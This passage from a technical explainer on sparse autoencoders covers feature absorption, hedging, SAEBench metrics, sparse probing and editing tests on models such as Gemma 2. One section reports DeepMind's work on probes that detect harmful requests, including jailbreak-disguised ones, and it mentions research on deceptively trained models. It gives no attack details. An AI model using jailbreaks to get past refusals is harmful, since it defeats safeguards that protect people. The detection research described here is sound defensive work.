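Let $f_S$ and $f_{snake}$ be the two feature directions, at right angles and of length 1. Ignoring all other features, the activation is $f_S$ on "sofa" and $f_S + f_{snake}$ on "snake". An SAE with separate latents needs two of them to reconstruct "snake". An SAE whose second latent has the direction $f_S + f_{snake}$ needs only one, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays off:

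$$\underbrace{1 \cdot f_S + 1 \cdot f_{snake}}_{\text{two active latents}} = \underbrace{1 \cdot (f_S + f_{snake})}_{\text{one active latent}}$$

Both reconstructions are exact, so the error term in the loss has no preference between them, and the sparsity term favors absorption.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 (none) and 1 (full). On "snake", the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$, and the "snake" latent has the value 1 and the direction $f_{snake} + \delta f_S$. The reconstruction stays exact, and the average L1 penalty is:

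$$p_{other} + p_{snake}\,(2 - \delta)$$

If 20% of tokens are other S-words and 5% are "snake", the average L1 penalty falls steadily from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof allows the combined direction to be longer than 1, but many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. The "snake" latent then needs a value of √2, so absorption still lowers the penalty on a "snake" token, but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. An L0 penalty doesn't fall until the general latent is completely off.

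The argument applies only when features form a hierarchy, in which one feature never appears without the other. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The SAE showed absorption when one of the rare features could occur only together with the common one, but it still recovered the other two features.

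Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the strength of the common feature varied, its latent usually still fired weakly alongside the rare feature. Its value was 0.22 with both features at full strength, compared with 1.00 for the common feature alone. When the rare feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the value was 0.67. Absorption also affects TopK designs, because it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features showed the same pattern.

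Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a shared "fruit" direction replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. They derive the L0 penalty above which the shared direction is cheaper:

$$\lambda_c = \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of specific features present at once, and $\alpha$ is the size of the part of each that the shared direction cannot reconstruct. Using one latent instead of $k$ saves $k - 1$ activations but adds an error of $k\alpha^2$, and the saving and the error balance at $\lambda_c$. With three features and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, $\lambda_c$ is 0.375. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried on artificial data.

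### Absorption in Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word's token. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and its weights define a direction for the concept.

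For each letter, they then found the latent in each 16k- and 65k-wide Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE that best matched the probe. They compared the latent with the probe on F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of words starting with that letter on which the latent fires). No SAE did as well as the probes on F1. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

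In one layer 3 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085 fires on that token instead, and also on variants such as "SHORT". Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

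Chanin and colleagues also checked that the language model uses this contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this gap by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model therefore gets the first letter of "short" from the part of the word's latent that points along the probe.

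The same suite also has cases of ordinary feature splitting. At layer 0, the SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 105 has one latent for lowercase l (number 7112) and another for capital L (7657). A classifier using both has an F1 about 0.08 higher than one using only the better latent. For the letter N, a second latent adds almost nothing.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted words that met all of these conditions:

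- The probe recognises the first letter, but every main latent for that letter is off.
- The latent whose removal does the most damage has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
- Its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. It also cannot be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because around layer 18 attention copies the first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Removing a latent at the original word then has little effect.

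### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the removal experiment with a calculation that works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption. It has four steps:

1. Take the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Use 80% of them to train a linear probe for each first letter, and keep the rest for testing. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is $p$.
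2. Choose the main latents for each letter. The first is the best single latent for recognising it. Add the next best as long as doing so raises F1 by more than 0.03, up to ten latents. If F1 goes from 0.81 to 0.88 to 0.89, the letter has two main latents. This rule keeps the test from treating ordinary splitting as absorption.
3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, measure how much of the direction $p$ the activation contains, and how much each active latent contributes.
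4. If the main latents contribute less than the activation contains, and other latents make up enough of the difference, calculate the score below. Otherwise the token scores 0.

$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M}, \qquad M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p), \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's activation value and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose the activation on "snake" has a projection of 9 onto $p$, of which the main latents contribute 2 and the absorbing latents 6. The score is 6/8, or 0.75. The remaining 1 is left out because the score measures only how the SAE divides up the part of the projection it represents.

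Three more invented tokens show how the rule behaves:

| Token | Projection of the activation | Main latents | Other latents with a positive contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| "short" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| "sofa" | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| "sand" | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The average absorption is 0.49. Karvonen and colleagues subtract this from 1 so that higher is better, which gives 0.51. Other papers report absorption itself, so readers have to check whether a higher figure means more absorption or less.

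#### The default thresholds

The fourth step depends on three settings: the minimum cosine between an absorbing latent and the probe, the minimum share of the projection that absorbing latents must account for, and the maximum number of absorbing latents. The published defaults are −1, 0 and the full width of the SAE. A cosine can't be lower than −1, so these defaults impose no limit, and any active latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if its projection onto $p$ is positive, however small.

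On "sofa", the contribution of 2 could come from 20 unrelated latents that each happen to contribute 0.1. If ten more latents contribute −0.1 each, the total is exactly 9 and the reconstruction is perfect. The score is 0.20 even though no latent has taken over anything from the main one, because the formula adds up the incidental positive contributions and leaves out the negative ones. On "sand", the same 20 latents add nothing to the score because the main latent supplies the full 9. A small difference in the main latent's value can therefore change a token's score from 0.20 to 0.

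Accidental overlaps should be more common at higher L0, because more latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so these overlaps cannot explain that trend and may make it look weaker than it is. They are a bigger problem when interpreting a single score. An SAE with no real absorption could still score above zero, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that specific latents have taken over a fifth of the concept.

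The removal experiment in the original test also showed that the language model relied on the absorbing latent. SAEBench drops this experiment, so it shows only that the latent points partly along the probe's direction, and the result depends on how well that direction matches the feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how noisy six of SAEBench's other measures are, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality.

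### Beyond first letters

First letters are convenient to test because the correct answers are certain and the vocabulary supplies thousands of examples. But all 26 tests concern spelling, which may not be typical of the concepts people want to study. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption and other tests using labelled concepts showed quite different patterns in Pythia-160M than in the much larger Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly, which would leave less for the test to measure.

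Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, seasons, countries, US cities, languages, numbers, colors, directions and animals. For example, a latent for "Tuesday" might absorb the general concept "weekday". They used occurrences in ordinary text instead of isolated vocabulary items. For GPT-2 small, they trained three SAEs of each design with 24,576 latents and a target L0 of 120.

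Absorption was also common in these families. It averaged 46% for Matryoshka SAEs, 53% for TopK and 55% for BatchTopK, though the TopK figure had a standard deviation of 18 points across training runs. On first letters, however, BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full absorption of the three, at 21%. A design's absorption score on spelling therefore may not predict its score on other concepts.

Dalili and Mahdavi also offer an explanation of splitting that does not involve hierarchies. Language models seem to arrange some concepts, such as the months, around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, but each latent has only one direction. If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error within 10% of the circle's radius, and 63 to keep it within 5%. If two can be active together, four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly.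 In an ordinary SAE for Mistral-7B, the 12 latents that contributed most to representing months each covered part of the pattern.

The proposed alternative, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of six decoder directions that switch on together. It reduced family absorption to 24% and full first-letter absorption to 9%. Loss recovered fell from 99.6–99.7% to 98.7%, leaving at least three times as much loss unrecovered, and the automated interpretability score was also lower. The family comparison favors SASA in one respect, because it scores each group as a single unit but scores the other SAEs one latent at a time. With groups of two directions, family absorption was 43%, not far below the Matryoshka figure, so much of the improvement on families depends on larger groups.

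### Matryoshka training and its cost

Matryoshka training attacks absorption through the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes, and the last term prevents dead latents. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "snake" latent is in a later one. If the general latent fires on "snake", the smallest group reconstructs $f_S$ and misses only $f_{snake}$, for a squared error of 1. If the general latent stays off, the group misses both directions and the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction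 loss, even though the full SAE would still reconstruct the token perfectly. This penalty disappears if both latents are in the same group, so the method depends on general concepts ending up in earlier groups than specific ones.

On artificial data with a hierarchy of features, an ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing when a more specific feature was present, while a Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less first-letter absorption than the alternatives but slightly worse reconstruction.

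The smallest groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In the earlier example, 20% of tokens have activation $f_S$ and 5% have activation $f_S + f_{snake}$. If an SAE has one latent, no offset and the same weights in its encoder and decoder, a latent that points along $f_S$ has an average squared error of 0.05. The best latent has a "snake" component about 0.24 times as large as its "starts with S" component, which reduces the error to 0.038. It reconstructs the other S-words slightly worse and "snake" much better. *Feature Hedging* reports a ratio of about a quarter in an experiment with these frequencies.

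Hedging can occur even when the features do not form a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, a latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. In the one-latent experiments, a stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing the training. If an old latent had partly encoded a concept that had no latent of its own, its decoder direction should lose that component once the concept gets one. They measured how much the old directions changed along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was most severe at widths of 4,096 and below but still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one example, adding a latent for style sheets in web pages mainly affected an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to them.

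Absorption makes a general latent such as "starts with S" less responsive to "snake", while hedging makes it more responsive. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso balance the two effects by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In their SAEs with five groups, weighting each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one gave better results on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation than either equal weights or ordinary training, and absorption remained low. Spurious correlation removal instead improved with higher weights, which they could not explain.

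The opposite effects can also change an absorption score. A "starts with S" latent with some "snake" mixed in will fire more strongly on "snake", which raises the main latents' contribution and lowers measured absorption. The score can therefore improve when a latent becomes less pure. This is relevant to Gemma Scope 2, whose SAEs all use Matryoshka training.

### When L0 is wrong

Hedging comes from having too few latents in total. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that too few active latents can make an SAE mix features in a similar way, even if it is wide enough. Suppose "snake" and "desert" often occur together and L0 is too low for both latents to fire. A "snake" latent that includes some "desert" will reconstruct activations better on average than one that represents only "snake".

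One test used artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but that SAE still had a lower MSE (2.73) than an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 (4.88). A sparsity-fidelity curve would therefore rank the wrong SAE above the correct one. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct.

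The starting L0 also mattered. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still learned the right features, but one that began at 2 never fully recovered. *Llama Scope* starts with many active latents and reduces the number, which is the safer direction, but this does not show that its final L0 is right.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check based on the decoder directions. Mixed latents share components, which makes them less perpendicular to one another. The check averages the absolute cosine over all pairs of the $M$ latents:

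$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

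There is good evidence that a low L0 can cause mixing, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right target. For Gemma 2 2B at layer 5, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest point was not at 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out values clearly too low. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, which suggests that no single value suits every latent in an SAE.

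Other tasks favor other L0 values. In Gemma Scope, the best first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best value differed between letters. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise across their measures, while Google recommends 30 to 60 for Gemma Scope 2. Users whose task depends on clean separation between related concepts have reason to try the upper end of a suite's L0 range. The check can help them choose an L0 only if the suite has several SAEs that differ in L0 and little else, as Gemma Scope does.

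## Finding known concepts with sparse probes

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can separate texts with a concept from texts without it. It works for any concept people can label, such as whether a text is in German or whether a review is positive, while absorption tests mostly concern spelling.

A k-sparse probe on an SAE may use only $k$ latents, whereas an ordinary probe can use every entry of the activation vector. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to find neurons that respond to particular contexts, and Gao and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs.

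### How the test works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, and record every latent's activation on every token.
2. Average each latent's activations over the tokens of a text, so that each text has one value per latent.
3. For each latent $i$, compare its mean on texts with the concept, $\bar{z}_i^{+}$, and on texts without it, $\bar{z}_i^{-}$.
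4. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences, and train a logistic classifier on them. The classifier converts a weighted sum of their values to a probability.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

The difference in the third step is:

$$\Delta_i = \left\lvert\, \bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-} \,\right\rvert$$

Suppose the concept is Python code and the other texts are in other programming languages:

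| Latent | Mean on Python | Mean on other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With $k$ = 1, the probe uses only latent A. With $k$ = 2, it adds latent B, which fires mainly on the other languages and so counts as evidence against Python.

A high score at $k$ = 1 means that one latent comes close to matching the concept. At $k$ = 5, a high score means only that a small group of latents contains enough information to identify the concept. If an SAE has split Python into one latent for function definitions and another for import statements, the score will be mediocre at $k$ = 1 and much better at $k$ = 5. But five latents can also score well together when none represents any part of the concept, as long as each is loosely correlated with it.

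The selection rule can also miss the best latent because it depends on the size of the activations. A latent that has a value of 50 on 5% of Python texts and never fires otherwise has a difference of 2.5, so it would displace latent A even though it misses 95% of the Python texts. An SAE may therefore have a matching latent even if its score at $k$ = 1 is low. Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule for SAEBench because it is fast and because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it did about as well as more complex ones.

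### The two versions in use

SAEBench's original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks are to recognise a person's profession from a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a text from the European Parliament, the programming language of a GitHub file, and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens. For GitHub files, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters, which often contain a licence notice that could reveal the programming language.

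The newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* makes these tasks available for any SAE that loads in the SAELens library. The newer version adds an L1 penalty to the classifier, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The program chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, training with several strengths on part of the training data and keeping the one that works best on the rest.

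Chanin, in the 2026 audit of SAEBench, describes the difference in size as "113 vs 5" datasets, but the two versions divide tasks into datasets differently. Each of the 113 is a single yes-or-no task, while SAEBench's five datasets provide 35 tasks. Many of the 113 are also closely related. For example, 21 test whether a text contains a particular phrase, and Kantamneni and colleagues credit the whole collection to 27 sources. The newer version is clearly broader, but not by the factor of more than 20 that the dataset counts suggest.

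Chanin ran both versions on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65k latents and is for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | SAEBench probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no tasks | 35 | 113 |
| Accuracy at $k$ = 1 | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Accuracy at $k$ = 5 | 0.852 | 0.800 |

The SAE scores better on sae-probes at $k$ = 1 but better on SAEBench's version at $k$ = 5, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, even for the same SAE.

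Karvonen and colleagues also ran the test without an SAE, choosing $k$ entries of the residual stream instead of $k$ latents. This baseline scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and every SAE did significantly better. Matryoshka SAEs did best at typical L0 values, but the highest scores at $k$ = 1 came from ReLU SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 above 200, although ReLU was the worst design for reconstruction. The scores were noisy and close together, so small differences between designs mean little.

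### Matching a latent to a concept

Researchers use sparse probing to assess an SAE's quality by testing whether it has a latent that matches a concept. They also use it to test whether SAE latents are the best way to detect the concept, which requires a comparison with methods that use no SAE. A latent that recognises Python with 95% accuracy is a good match, even if an ordinary probe reaches 99%. Karvonen and colleagues present sparse probing as a diagnostic test, and 0.65 is a suitable baseline only for that purpose.

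Even as a diagnosis, a high score needs checking. Kantamneni and colleagues found the best single latent for each of their tasks in a 131k-wide Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B, then had a language model describe it. They scored the latents by AUROC (0.5 is chance):

| Task | AUROC of the best latent | Automated description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms | The latent fits the task |
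| Is the place in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors | The description is wrong |
| Is the headline from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers | An accidental correlation |
| Is the news article on a given topic? | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation | The latent responds to the length of the text |

The news articles come from AG News, which is also one of SAEBench's five datasets. A single latent separated three AG News topics almost perfectly, apparently without representing any of them. SAEBench cuts texts to the same maximum length and averages over tokens, so its news tasks may not have this flaw, but an accuracy score would not reveal it if they did.

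The "living room" latent has a different limitation: it detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, which an English test set cannot reveal. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

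### Comparison with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAEs are useful for detection. They expected ordinary probes to outperform SAE probes when clean data was plentiful, because an SAE's latents cannot contain more information than the activation they come from. But they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns when data was scarce or unreliable.

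They tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best, and used activations from only the last token of each text. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k, 131k or a million latents. The five competing methods used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

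In a fair comparison, the method must be chosen before seeing the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a user who has a "quiver" of methods and picks the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. They measured how the user's test score changed when SAE probes were added to the quiver.

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A user who chooses the method with the higher validation score picks the SAE probe and gets 0.87 on the test data, 0.02 lower than if logistic regression had been the only option.

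| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training texts | The user picked an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression |
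| Covariate shift (test texts unlike the training texts) | Eight tasks | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels or the wrong kind of text is a poor basis for choosing a method. Their changes to the test texts included translating them and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Using SAEs from *Llama Scope*, they again found no average gain on Llama-3.1-8B in the first four conditions. Eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 also showed no statistically significant improvement over time, although reconstruction had improved.

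#### How stronger baselines changed the result

The project's early results were much more favourable. In a blog post originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, Kantamneni and Engels reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time as the amount of training data varied, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training texts. When many labels were wrong, SAE probes did better on more than 60% of datasets. The researchers later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

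A 35% win rate is compatible with no average gain. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when data was scarce. Users benefit only if they can predict which tasks SAE probes will do better on.

Another apparent advantage came from using the whole text. Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse when each latent was represented by its highest value on any token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The researchers then gave them a way to use every token:

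$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is the direction of the concept. With this option available, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

Using one layer for every task may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. A reader of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's post about the paper, pointed out that a concept might have a clean latent at one layer but not at another. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weak signals, but a sparse probe cannot. The reply agreed in principle but said the effect would probably be small.

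### DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task with a clear practical use. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect requests for harmful help, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also contributed to Kantamneni and colleagues' study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

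The team used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for testing how well the probes generalized to unfamiliar prompts. The unfamiliar prompts came from different sources, used different jailbreaks and included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction.

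An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had expected a small set of meaningful latents to carry over better.

The SAEs had not been trained on real chat conversations, which might have explained the result. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

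#### Where the information was lost

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the language model. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or its latents may represent accidental patterns in the training prompts just as well as the real signal, in which case limiting the probe to a few latents would not favor the real signal.

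Another experiment helps separate these explanations. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of on a few latents, so the probes could use everything the SAE had preserved. Compared with probes on the original activations, their AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With the chat-trained SAE, the loss on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. The limit on the number of latents cannot explain this loss, so at least part of the problem came from the SAE itself. The experiment also shows that an SAE can seem to preserve a concept almost perfectly when it is tested only on familiar kinds of text.

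Sam Marks, one of SAEBench's authors, argued in a comment on the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. This is a good objection to the sparse-probe results, but it does not explain the loss of 0.048, because a perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error.

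Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the one in the labels. A probe trained on the labels would then score higher than the latent, even though the latent would be a better guide to how the model represents the concept. Sparse probing with human labels cannot test this explanation. The commenter proposed testing whether latents can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse.

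#### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

After these results, the team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" and work on other topics, including comparing models and studying models trained to be deceptive. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but they did not call them useless.

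Smith and colleagues call the probing result disheartening but not enough to justify the change by itself. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' paper and negative results on unlearning and steering. Nanda added in the comments that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team did not abandon SAEs altogether, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

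### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong task. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept first and then tries to detect or change it. Ordinary methods suit this well because they can use labelled examples. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more valuable when the researcher does not know which concept to look for.

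The paper's main example is a method for generating hypotheses about a set of texts, such as why some news headlines attract more readers. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict readership, and has a language model describe them. Movva and colleagues found that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and human raters rated its hypotheses more helpful.

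The other main example is Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". They probably would not have thought to test for that concept in advance.

Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. Once researchers have used a latent to find a concept, such as surprise in headlines, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether surprise predicts readership. They no longer need the latent, so it does not matter if it missed half of the surprising headlines. If they used the latent for detection, those misses would be errors in the final result.

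#### How well the reply holds up

The distinction fits the published results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and they acknowledge that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts. Their two main examples also provide little direct evidence about the public suites. The headline study used its own SAEs, trained on representations of whole texts, and Anthropic used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as a type of SAE.

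Both teams that reported negative results also used public SAEs to find unexpected faults in their datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so the team removed this clue before the main comparison. Removing it probably helped the ordinary probe too, since it could have learned the same shortcut.

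Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the best latent fired mainly on full stops, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with one. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for bad grammar often conflicted with labels that seemed to be wrong. One sentence labelled grammatical was "An example of these substances be tobacco." A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels 25% of the time.

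However, ordinary logistic regression could find the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the human-or-ChatGPT classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The classifier trained on CoLA also flagged mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and Engels still say that SAEs made the work considerably easier. An SAE also lists several possible clues separately, while an ordinary probe combines them into one direction, so the second or third most important clue could be harder to find without an SAE.

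The evidence suggests that SAEs are a convenient way to generate ideas, but it is not clear that they are better than simpler methods. This is a narrower claim than the one in the title of Peng and colleagues' paper. Marks gives another example from an exercise in auditing a language model, where SAEs seemed to have an advantage until simple semantic search also did well.

Sparse probing also remains relevant despite the reply. Peng and colleagues point out that the rabbit example depends on a precise latent, because one that fired on all animals would not have shown that the model was planning a rhyme. Probing at $k$ = 1 measures whether single latents match single concepts, although only for concepts that people already know.

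Checking a discovery afterwards can expose a false lead, but it can't reveal which concepts the SAE has no latent for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that such gaps could be large. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real language models may differ, but failing to find a concept among an SAE's latents does not show that the model doesn't represent it.

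## Editing tasks: removing, swapping and unlearning concepts

Sparse probing shows only that a latent's activation correlates with a concept. Editing tests, which change the latents and measure the effect, are harder to do well on. Suppose an SAE represents gender in short biographies with three latents: one for "she" and "her", one for female first names, and one for women's organisations. A probe on the pronoun latent alone would be very accurate, because nearly every biography contains a pronoun. But setting that latent to zero would leave the other two active, and a classifier could still use them to predict that the person is a woman. An edit can also remove too much. If one latent fires on both women and nursing, zeroing it also removes information about the person's profession.

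Karvonen and colleagues call the two requirements completeness (a small set of latents carries the whole concept) and isolation (different concepts have different latents). Four of SAEBench's eight metrics are editing tests. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation edit the input to a simple classifier. RAVEL and the unlearning test edit the language model's activations while it answers questions.

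### Spurious correlation removal

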